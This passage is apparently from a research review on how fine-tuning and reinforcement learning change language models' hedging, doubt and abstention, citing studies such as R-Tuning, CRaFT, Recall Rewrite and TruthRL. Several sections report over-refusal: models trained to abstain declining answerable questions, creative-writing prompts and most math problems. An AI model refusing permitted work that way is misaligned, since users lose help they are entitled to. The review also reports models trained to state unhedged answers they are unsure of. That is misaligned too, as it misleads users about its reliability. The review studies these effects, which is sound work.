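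The hedged papers contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. An author who hedges that much may seem to be claiming less, so some of the penalty could reflect a change in meaning. That objection is weaker for Fein and colleagues' test, which added a single short phrase to an answer. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that language models evaluating job interview candidates also favored confident answers over hedged ones with identical technical content.

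### Removing the bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tested a repair that needs no retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged answers, did the same for plain answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. Before the model computes a score, the repair removes the part of its activation h that lies along this direction:

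h′ = h − (p · h)p

The bias shrank in all five models. A model now scored the plain version of an answer higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when it had ranked them wrongly. This is close to what a developer would want, because the reward for hedging then depends on whether the reward model can identify the correct answer.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the final layer of a reward model and choose which biases to correct for each new dataset. The attributes they target include confidence and length. Combining several corrections raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 to 18.0 percentage points on three tests of bias. Those averages mix different biases, so they don't show how much hedged answers gained. When the researchers used an edited reward model to train other models, they measured verbosity, flattery and general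 quality, but not hedging.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias may strengthen another. Models sometimes write longer answers when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and explanations. A developer who penalizes length to stop padding could therefore penalize hedges too, even if the reward model doesn't itself penalize uncertain wording.

### Doubt inside the reasoning

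Reasoning models also express doubt while they work, with phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" The self-distillation study by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, found that a model expresses much less doubt when it can see the solution as it writes, and that fine-tuning on these responses lowers its scores.

In this loop, the model plays two parts. As the student, it answers a question x without help. As the teacher, it sees the same question together with the correct solution c. At each point in the student's answer y, both assign probabilities to the next token, and training reduces the total difference between them:

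Σ_t KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, c, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the answer up to that point, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher has little reason to express uncertainty, so the student learns to sound certain about problems it must solve without help.

With full solutions, this training lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's scores by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems that were not in the training data. GRPO, which rewarded correct answers without showing solutions, raised the scores slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC.

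GRPO also increased the number of doubt words in the DeepSeek model's reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, it increased them with thinking mode off, where the model starts with short answers, but reduced them with thinking mode on. A reward for correct answers therefore doesn't necessarily remove doubt from the reasoning. If rechecking a step leads to more correct answers, the reward reinforces the rechecking and the doubt words that go with it.

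Kim and colleagues tested whether losing doubt words causes harm by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten they had been counting, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than with the informed teacher. This is better causal evidence than a correlation between doubt and accuracy. But penalizing "check" or "alternatively" may also discourage checking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing the words from the effect of checking less.

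Less doubt was not always harmful. On chemistry questions, training with an informed teacher shortened the reasoning and improved scores. The training and test questions came from the same six types, so the model could rely on familiar procedures. In mathematics, the model also learned quickly with this method when given up to 128 training problems, but the method fell behind GRPO with 512. Doubt seems more useful when a model faces many kinds of problem, including ones it hasn't practiced.

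In the main experiments, the teacher was a fixed copy of the original model. When Kim and colleagues instead updated the teacher slowly toward the student, responses became even shorter and scores fell further. They describe a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. A correctness filter has no such teacher, so repeated rounds of filtering won't necessarily have the same effect.

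### Fine-tuning on correct answers without the doubt

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by much of the same team, removed expressions of doubt without showing the model a solution. The researchers told each model to "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps". They then fine-tuned it on its own reasoning traces from 800 problems that it solved correctly under this instruction. The table shows how many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems each model solved in a single attempt.

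| Model | Original | After fine-tuning on traces without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 (80.0%) | 13 (43.3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 (50.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The models lost accuracy even though every training trace was correct, so a developer who checked only the final answers would have had no warning. But the researchers used an instruction to remove the doubt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a correctness filter would remove it from reasoning that the model wrote freely.

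The size of the losses is also uncertain. There were only 30 problems, so each answer changes a score by 3.3 percentage points. The original models' scores are the best from several decoding settings. The original 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 80.0% at its best setting and 50.0% at temperature zero, which the researchers used for their other fine-tuned models. If they also tested the fine-tuned version of this model at temperature zero, the like-for-like drop is from 50.0% to 43.3%, or two problems.

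Kim and colleagues report that the Qwen base models rarely express doubt. In 4,800 solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base recovered from a wrong path only 22 times, and only three of those corrections began with doubt rather than a visible error. Losing something so rare can hardly explain a fall from five problems to one. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of the model's own answers may have done some of the damage, and training a second copy on 800 ordinary correct traces would have shown how much. The self-distillation study made this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and training on ordinary traces lowered its AIME 2024 score by less than 4 points.

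The companion paper has more direct evidence that doubt can help. The researchers cut off failed solutions by two Qwen base models partway through, inserted a short expression of doubt, and let the models continue. Around 15% of the failed attempts recovered, although the inserted words gave no hint of where the error was. When the researchers cut the solutions off 90% of the way through and inserted nothing, almost none recovered.

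### Doubt for the solver and doubt for the reader

Doubt can help a model solve a problem even if most of its doubts are mistaken. Kim and colleagues sampled moments when four reasoning models expressed doubt about their work although they had met no visible error. On average, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4% of these cases. In the rest, the model used some extra tokens and could then confirm the step and continue.

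A reader can't so easily dismiss a false alarm, such as a hedge on a correct answer. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the answers with hedged openings. People would spend much of their time checking correct answers if a model expressed every doubt from its reasoning, and they would mistake its guesses for knowledge if it expressed none.

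People chose well when the AI's hedges matched its errors. In a 50-round version of the task, participants whose AI hedged only its wrong answers made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group's AI gave five wrong answers with emphatic confidence during the first 20 rounds. That group made the right choice in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the AI's wording was reliable by then.

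Training can affect doubt in the reasoning differently from doubt in the final answer. A correctness reward reinforces "wait, let me check" when the check leads to a correct answer. "I'm not certain" in the final answer comes too late to change the result, so answer matching gives it no credit, and many reward models penalize it. A model can therefore express plenty of doubt in its reasoning and still give an unhedged answer, as some of the models in AbstentionBench did. Counting doubt words in the reasoning would not detect this loss of hedging. Developers would have to compare the wording of final answers with how often those answers are right.

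## How can honest non-answers be written into the fine-tuning data?

Unanswerable questions mixed into reinforcement learning, as in the work of Song and colleagues, teach a model to notice when nobody could answer. A model also needs to learn which ordinary questions are beyond it, and those differ from one model to the next. Refusal-aware tuning builds this information into the fine-tuning data in five steps:

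1. The model answers each training question one or more times, and a program or a judge model checks the answers.
2. A rule uses the results to sort the questions into known and unknown.
3. Developers write a target response for each question. Known questions keep a correct answer, and unknown ones get "I don't know" or an answer marked as uncertain.
4. Developers decide how many examples of each kind to include.
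5. They fine-tune the model on the mixture.

Refusal-aware tuning samples and checks answers in the same way as a correctness filter. The filter then drops questions with no correct samples, while refusal-aware tuning keeps them and gives them a new target.

### Asking each question once

In an early method, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had models of 3 to 13 billion parameters answer each training question once and compared the answer with the reference. They then trained each model on the reference answer in every case, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

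In this form, R-Tuning teaches the model to hedge rather than abstain. After training, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure of each answer and ranked the answers by its confidence. In ten of twelve comparisons, R-Tuning was better than ordinary fine-tuning at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "The answer is unknown", so the model learns to abstain. The table combines the published answer rates and accuracies into shares of all test questions. ParaRel is a set of short factual questions.

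| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | Ordinary | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | R-Tuning-R | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | Ordinary | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | R-Tuning-R | 4.4% | 5.1% | 90.4% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | Ordinary | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | R-Tuning-R | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |

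On ParaRel, the variant removed about five sixths of the wrong answers and two fifths of the right ones. On MMLU, the smaller model lost nearly all its right answers, but many of those were probably guesses, since before tuning it scored 26.8% on this four-option test, where guessing would score 25%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, one of them from SelfAware. Like Song and colleagues' test, these sets contained no answerable questions, so the results cannot show over-refusal.

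A single sampled answer is a noisy test of knowledge. In the example with 1,000 questions, one sample per question would label 50 of the 500 known questions as unknown. It would also label 75 half-known and 4 unknown questions as known. Multiple choice makes this worse, because a random guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time.

### Asking several times

Another variant, R-Tuning-U, asks each question ten times and measures how much the answers disagree, using their entropy:

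u = −Σ p_j ln p_j

where p_j is the share of the ten samples that gave answer j. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and a five–five split has an entropy of 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". Sorting the questions this way requires no reference answers, but it marks half of them as uncertain however much the model knows. A model that makes the same mistake ten times also looks certain. R-Tuning-U ranked answers better than the single-probe version in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU.

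*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes an "I don't know" dataset built separately for each model from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. A question counts as known if the model's rate of correct answers reaches a threshold, and all other questions get a fixed refusal as their target. The default threshold is 1.0, so one wrong sample is enough to make a question unknown. In the 1,000-question example, with ten samples per question, each of the 500 known questions has a 90% success rate and would pass only 35% of the time, so about 326 of them would be paired with "I don't know".

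*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different rule, which Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Llama 3 wrote factual questions about snippets of its own pretraining data, answered each question several times, and judged the answers. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, it wrote a refusal to use as the training target. Because the questions cover text that the model has already seen, they test what it retained from pretraining. The rule targets confident mistakes, so a question that the model sometimes gets right does not receive a refusal.

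### Why the rule needs a threshold

A developer could add abstentions to filtered self-training by keeping one for each question that has no correct samples. The table applies this rule to the 1,000-question example and compares it with a rule that keeps an abstention when fewer than 10% of a question's samples are correct.

| Samples per question | No correct sample: unknown questions | No correct sample: half-known questions | Under 10% correct: unknown questions | Under 10% correct: half-known questions |
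|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 184 | 95 | 184 | 95 |
| 16 | 145 | 3 | 192 | 19 |
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

More sampling seems to help the simple rule avoid abstaining on half-known questions, but it also leaves fewer abstentions overall. With four samples, the rule produces 279 abstentions, about a third of them on half-known questions. With 16 samples, it produces about 148, only 3 of them on half-known questions. With 256 samples, the number used in some of the *TruthRL* comparisons, only about one abstention remains.

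The simple rule tests whether the model ever produces the right answer, and with enough attempts it almost always does. The rule therefore needs a threshold on the success rate. With a 10% threshold, more samples make the sorting more accurate, and 256 samples separate the two groups almost perfectly. With four samples, the threshold changes nothing, since one correct answer is already a 25% success rate.

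*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses a definition that fits this approach. It represents a model's capability on a question q by its expected accuracy over all the responses r it might give:

Σ p(r | q) · correct(r)

where correct(r) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for any other. The share of correct samples estimates this number. The aim in that paper is for the model to state the number as its confidence before it answers, about 25% for a half-known question. Stating a number avoids a fixed cut-off and leaves the decision about which answers to trust to the user. A developer who wants plain abstentions still has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

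### A template or the model's own words

Each question the rule selects needs a refusal as its training target, and the model has often written one already. Of the 279 questions with no correct answer among four samples, about 263 would have at least one "I don't know" among those samples.

*Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used refusals that the model had generated itself. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system adds documents to the prompt. Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters generated several answers to each training question, with and without the documents, and also generated refusals when instructed to refuse everything. Each model then compared its candidates with the reference answer and chose the best one, or a refusal if none was correct.

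The method resembles STaR's rationalization, except that the extra instruction leads the model to a refusal instead of an answer. The model then learns to produce that refusal without the instruction.

The argument for self-generated text is that training on it requires less change to the model. Fine-tuning pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If the next target token has probability p, the push on its raw score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.5 for an opening token the model would use half the time and 0.999 for one it would use once in a thousand times. Finlayson and colleagues argue that training on responses a model would be unlikely to write can encourage hallucination (false but plausible answers).

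Another possible disadvantage of a fixed template is that a model can learn it as a stock reply, since the wording never changes. Some refusals in this experiment were specific to the question, for example pointing out that the retrieved passage never mentioned the character the user had asked about. To learn to write such refusals, a model has to attend to the question and the passage.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 73.8% to 80.1%, compared with 75.2% after training on the dataset's original answers. For the smaller model, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 80.6%, compared with 79.2%. But the original models would have correctly answered 54.2% of the questions that the larger trained model refused, and 51.4% of those that the smaller one refused.

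No experiment changed only the wording of the refusals. The method also replaced the human-written answers with self-generated ones, so the improvement may have come from the new answers.

### What the other examples teach

Adding abstentions to the data doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions with retrieved documents. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, the model abstained 11.8% of the time before training. After training on reference answers alone, it never abstained. Replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know" raised the rate to only 1.2% when the researchers chose the questions at random, and 2.2% when they chose questions whose documents were insufficient to answer them.

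The way the researchers picked the final model may have contributed. They saved a copy after each pass through the data and kept the one with the most correct answers, which favors a model that guesses.

Many of the remaining examples also encouraged guessing. In the second dataset, HotpotQA, only about 44% of the available questions came with sufficient documents. If 20% of the training examples had insufficient documents and "I don't know" as the target, roughly another 36% had insufficient documents but a definite answer as the target. The model may already have been able to answer some of those questions without the documents, but the researchers did not select examples on that basis.

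Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested more directly how the other examples affect abstention. Their method, Recall Rewrite, edits existing training responses to match what the base model knows:

1. A stronger model splits each response into separate factual claims and writes five questions about each claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive an answer that contradicts it.
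4. The stronger model removes the unknown claims from the response, or writes a refusal if too little remains.

The researchers then varied the claims in the training responses for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Every version of the data had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and 302 with refusals. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Supported claims in the rest |
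|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The model almost stopped declining when half of the claims in its training answers were unknown to it, even though the number of refusals in the training data stayed the same. A plausible explanation is that such answers teach the model to state facts whether or not it knows them, which cancels the effect of the refusals. The experiment used one model and one dataset. The answers also became shorter, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, as the share of known claims fell, so that share was not the only difference between the versions.

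This result matters for filtered self-training because some of the answers that pass the filter are lucky guesses. STaR's rationalizations and a stronger teacher's answers can contain many more facts that the trained model could not reliably produce itself.

Becker and colleagues also compared two ways of training on the base model's own answers. The earlier method, FLAME, uses the answers unfiltered, while the new one, Evidence Rewrite, keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports and allows a refusal if too few survive. On questions about invented concepts, abstention recall was 43.9% with FLAME and 50.9% with Evidence Rewrite. It fell to 39.1% when the researchers also had the base model write longer answers before filtering. The three variants ranked in the same order on two other sets of questions. Filtering out false claims doesn't have to reduce abstention if the method can write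 a refusal when little is left.

Recall Rewrite made models more cautious overall. With the full method, Qwen3-4B declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The share of supported claims in the biographies it did write rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but their number fell from 5,061 to 2,561. In a separate test of following instructions, the training also led the model to refuse 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, where it had no facts to get wrong.

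### Why models start to over-refuse

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) introduced scores for this problem that compare a model's responses before and after training. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions that the original model got right and the trained model declines. The prudence score measures how often the trained model declines questions it would otherwise fail. The honesty score combines them:

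honesty = ½ (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this honesty score ranks the worse of two trained models higher. Both models answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, but one gets 20 wrong and the other only 15. The model with 20 wrong answers scores 0.80, and the one with 15 scores 0.794. The better model scores lower because it declines more questions that the original model got right, and the score doesn't count the newly learned answers that make up for them.

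They trace over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data. One, a "static conflict," occurs when similar questions get opposite targets. For example, a model might know the capital of Benin but not that of Togo, and internally represent the two questions almost identically. Training it to answer one and decline the other can make it decline both.

To measure these conflicts, the researchers counted the "I don't know" questions that were nearly identical to an answered question, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The count fell when they selected examples by the model's certainty as well as its correctness. They argue that certainty varies smoothly between similar questions, whereas correctness can change abruptly. The fall in the count is better evidence than their mathematical argument, which is loose because the probability of the right answer also varies smoothly until someone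 applies a cut-off to it.

Fine-tuning can create a "dynamic conflict" by making the model able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know". To look for such changes, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on up to a few thousand questions that it already answered correctly and with certainty, then probed it again. They call this rehearsal training. Among questions on which correctness had been below 0.5, it rose for 69% on MMLU but only 12% to 23% on TriviaQA. These figures include very small increases, so they overstate how many questions changed from unknown to known.

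The CRaFT method removes both kinds of conflict before the real fine-tuning. It uses "I don't know" as the target answer only for questions that the model usually gets wrong and on which it did not improve in the rehearsal, starting with those on which the model is least certain. For the answered examples, it chooses the questions on which the model is most certain. It discards the rest, which may include questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Llama 3's probing rule would pair such questions with a refusal.

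The table shows Llama 3 8B's percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The model was trained on questions from MMLU and TriviaQA, and tested on Natural Questions to see whether the effect carried over.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 |
| Original model, told it can say "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 |
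| Tuning with labels based on correctness alone | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

CRaFT was proposed as a remedy for over-refusal, but across two models and four tests, it gave fewer right answers than the simpler tuning in seven of eight comparisons. It also gave fewer wrong answers in seven of eight. It made the models more cautious and better at choosing when to abstain. On MMLU, right answers fell by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0. Abstaining at random would have removed only about one wrong answer for every three right ones.

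Zhu and colleagues prefer CRaFT because of their own score, which works out as

score = right − wrong × (original right / original wrong)

On MMLU, under this scoring, each wrong answer cancels about two right ones, which gives CRaFT 34.0 and the simpler method 20.4. CRaFT would score lower only if a wrong answer cancelled less than about 0.9 of a right one. The tuning did not carry over well to a new set of questions, Natural Questions, where CRaFT scored 0.4 and the model without this tuning, when allowed to say "I don't know", scored 5.0.

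The high share of refusals in the training data may also have encouraged over-refusal, since every refusal-tuned model in these experiments trained on four "I don't know" examples for each answer. But in Becker and colleagues' comparison, the data had about six answers for each refusal, and the model still declined more than 40% of the biographies when its training answers contained only known claims. A developer therefore can't predict the abstention rate from the share of refusals in the data.

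### Questions that come with documents

A question's label may become wrong when a search system adds documents to the prompt, because the documents may contain an answer the model doesn't know or distract it from one it does. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested both situations with Qwen2.5-7B. They compared R-Tuning with a version that included irrelevant documents in the training prompts. Its target was the correct answer if the model knew it without help and "I don't know" otherwise.

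The table gives the over-refusal rate, the share of questions the model could answer without documents but declined. The figure in brackets is the share of all questions that it answered correctly or rightly declined.

| Documents in the test prompt | Original model | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (42.7%) | 10.5% (45.7%) | 3.9% (48.7%) |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% (29.0%) | 67.8% (45.7%) | 27.0% (62.0%) |
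| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% (86.3%) | 6.6% (83.0%) | 17.1% (78.7%) |

When every document was irrelevant, R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal, while training with irrelevant documents reduced it. However, the documents used in the second method never contained the answer, and the trained model declined more often even when a relevant document was present. The scores in the last row should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers did not relabel the questions after adding a document that could be used to answer them.

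Retrieved documents can also make a model abstain too rarely. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the abstention rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1% to 52%, and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop was appropriate because the documents often supplied the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Developers of systems that use retrieval therefore need to probe the model with the documents in place and label each question together with its documents.

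### Labels that go out of date

Each round of self-training produces a new model, which may answer different questions correctly. Suppose one round raises the success rate on the half-known questions in the 1,000-question example from 25% to 60%. Under the rule with four samples, 95 of these questions had "I don't know" as their target. If the developer reuses those labels, the next model learns to decline 95 questions, about 57 of which its predecessor would have answered correctly. Sampling again from the improved model would leave only about 8 half-known questions without a correct answer.

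The new probe has to require an answer. Otherwise, the rule can count learned abstention as ignorance and keep an old label. Suppose the model has learned to abstain 90% of the time on questions with these labels and is right in 60% of the remaining samples. Each sample then has a 6% chance of being correct, so all four samples fail 78% of the time and the rule keeps the label. If the prompt requires a definite answer, all four fail only 2.6% of the time.

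Labels can also go out of date when a model forgets some facts, as Nakamura and colleagues' models did over repeated rounds of self-training. If a developer keeps an old correct answer to a question the model can no longer answer, the example trains the model to state something it doesn't know. Becker and colleagues' comparison suggests that enough such examples would also weaken abstention on other questions.

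In distillation, the teacher often knows more than the student, so labels based on what the teacher knows can be wrong for the student from the start. Zhang and colleagues labeled the questions separately for each model. On MMLU, the untuned LLaMA-13B answered 41.4% of the questions correctly and LLaMA-7B answered 26.8%. If they had used the larger model's labels for the smaller one, at least 14 of every 100 questions would have been labeled as known even though the smaller model got them wrong.

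A self-training loop whose prompts require an answer already produces the counts needed for new labels, because it samples and checks answers to every question in each round. In distillation, the samples usually come from the teacher, so the developer also has to run the student on the training questions.

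## Can the reward make abstaining worthwhile?

Refusal-aware tuning depends on a list of questions the model can't answer, which goes out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning can work without such a list. If the reward penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions, the model can learn from its current answers when abstaining yields more reward. In the best results so far, this removed more than half of the wrong answers and far fewer right ones. The outcome depends heavily on the size of the penalty and on how well the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

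### How likely must an answer be to be right?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

The expected reward for answering is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with L = 4.5 it is 82%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses a penalty of 4, so its threshold is 80%. With L = 0, as in a binary reward, the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

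Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on classifiers that may decline to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which an error has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of c, and the classifier should answer only if its probability p of being right exceeds 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) gives the same threshold as above. The decision depends only on whether p is above the threshold, so if the threshold is 80%, the classifier should answer whether p is 88% or 96%.

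In the 1,000-question example, the model's answers are right 92% of the time on known questions, 36% on half-known ones and 5% on unknown ones. With a penalty of 1 or 4.5, it should answer the known questions and abstain on the others. A penalty of 0.5 would make the half-known questions worth answering too, and a penalty of 19 would make abstaining the best choice on every question.

Developers can also give abstention its own reward, a, which changes the threshold to (L + a)/(1 + L). When L = 1, setting a to −0.5 lowers the threshold to 25%, and setting it to 0.5 raises the threshold to 75%.

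In training, p is the probability that the checker marks the answer correct. If the checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model with a 50% threshold has to be correct more than 71% of the time for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### How the penalty works in GRPO

Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a question, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under a binary reward they score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Under a ternary reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the second response is correct instead, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the abstention's advantage is −1.

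The same reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model gets right. In the *TruthRL* experiments, Wei and colleagues found that abstention became more common during training in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with a correct answer.

A larger penalty has less effect than the threshold formula suggests. With L = 4.5, the abstention and the wrong answer score 0 and −4.5, but their advantages are still +1 and −1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size of the penalty has no effect in any group with only two different rewards, so it matters only when a group contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. With one of each, the abstention's advantage is 0 for L = 1 and about +0.5 for L = 4.5.

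Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out what this means for a model that rarely answers. Most of its groups contain at most one answer, and that answer's advantage depends on whether it is right but not on the penalty L. The effective threshold for answering is therefore 50%, whatever L the developer chose. With L = 4.5, training would encourage answers that are between 50% and 82% likely to be right, even though abstaining would earn more reward on average under the chosen rule.

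### The TruthRL experiments

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents. They always prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge the answers. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on CRAG with documents. Abstentions are all responses that were neither right nor wrong.

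| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with some abstentions | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
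| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. If the model had abstained equally often but at random, it would have lost about 14 points of right answers and avoided only 9 points of wrong ones. The model had therefore learned a good deal about when to abstain. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

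The ternary reward reduced accuracy more when the models had to rely on memory. Without documents, Qwen's average accuracy over the four tests was 22.7% before training, 28.6% with the binary reward and 18.6% with the ternary reward. With the ternary reward, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% before training to 12.9%, and it abstained on more than two thirds of the questions. Llama's accuracy fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, tested with documents, ternary training cut wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 51%.

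Wei and colleagues rank the methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains would score zero. On MuSiQue, both of the smaller models scored below zero after ternary training, with and without documents. They still answered too often by this measure, since they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, again using Llama on CRAG with documents.

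| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that the neutral reward is best, but their score weighs right answers, wrong answers and abstentions exactly as that reward does, which favors this result. If each wrong answer cancelled two right ones, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher.

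Wei and colleagues also tested a version that added information about what the model knew. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, labeled the question as unknown if none was correct, and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on it. This improved results with the binary reward but slightly lowered the average score with the ternary one. They blame the labels, which they fixed before training and did not update as the model changed.

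### A filter that keeps some abstentions

The rejection-sampling arm of this study is the closest published test of a filter designed to preserve abstention. If the model missed a question in all 256 samples, the researchers kept a reasoning trace that ended in "I don't know". Otherwise, they kept one that ended in the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model on its own traces.

The filter worked well for Qwen. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 48.4%, abstention rose from 15.9% to 27.8%, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point. With documents, wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 30.2%. For Llama, wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 56.8% without documents and barely changed with them.

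Llama's result is less of a failure if the aim is only to keep the abstentions a model already has. Its abstention rate without documents fell from 14.8% to 11.5%, whereas fine-tuning on reference answers reduced it to zero. The 256-sample rule for keeping abstentions was also very strict. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on the correct traces alone, which would show how much the "I don't know" traces contributed.

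The training methods differed most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems very different from the factual questions used in training. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it solved only 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. After rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it solved 79.5% and abstained on 0.9%, and with the ternary reward, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Fine-tuning on reference answers alone also reduced accuracy sharply, to 16.3%. R-Tuning therefore probably failed both because training on bare answers damaged step-by-step reasoning and because refusals learned on factual questions spread to mathematics.

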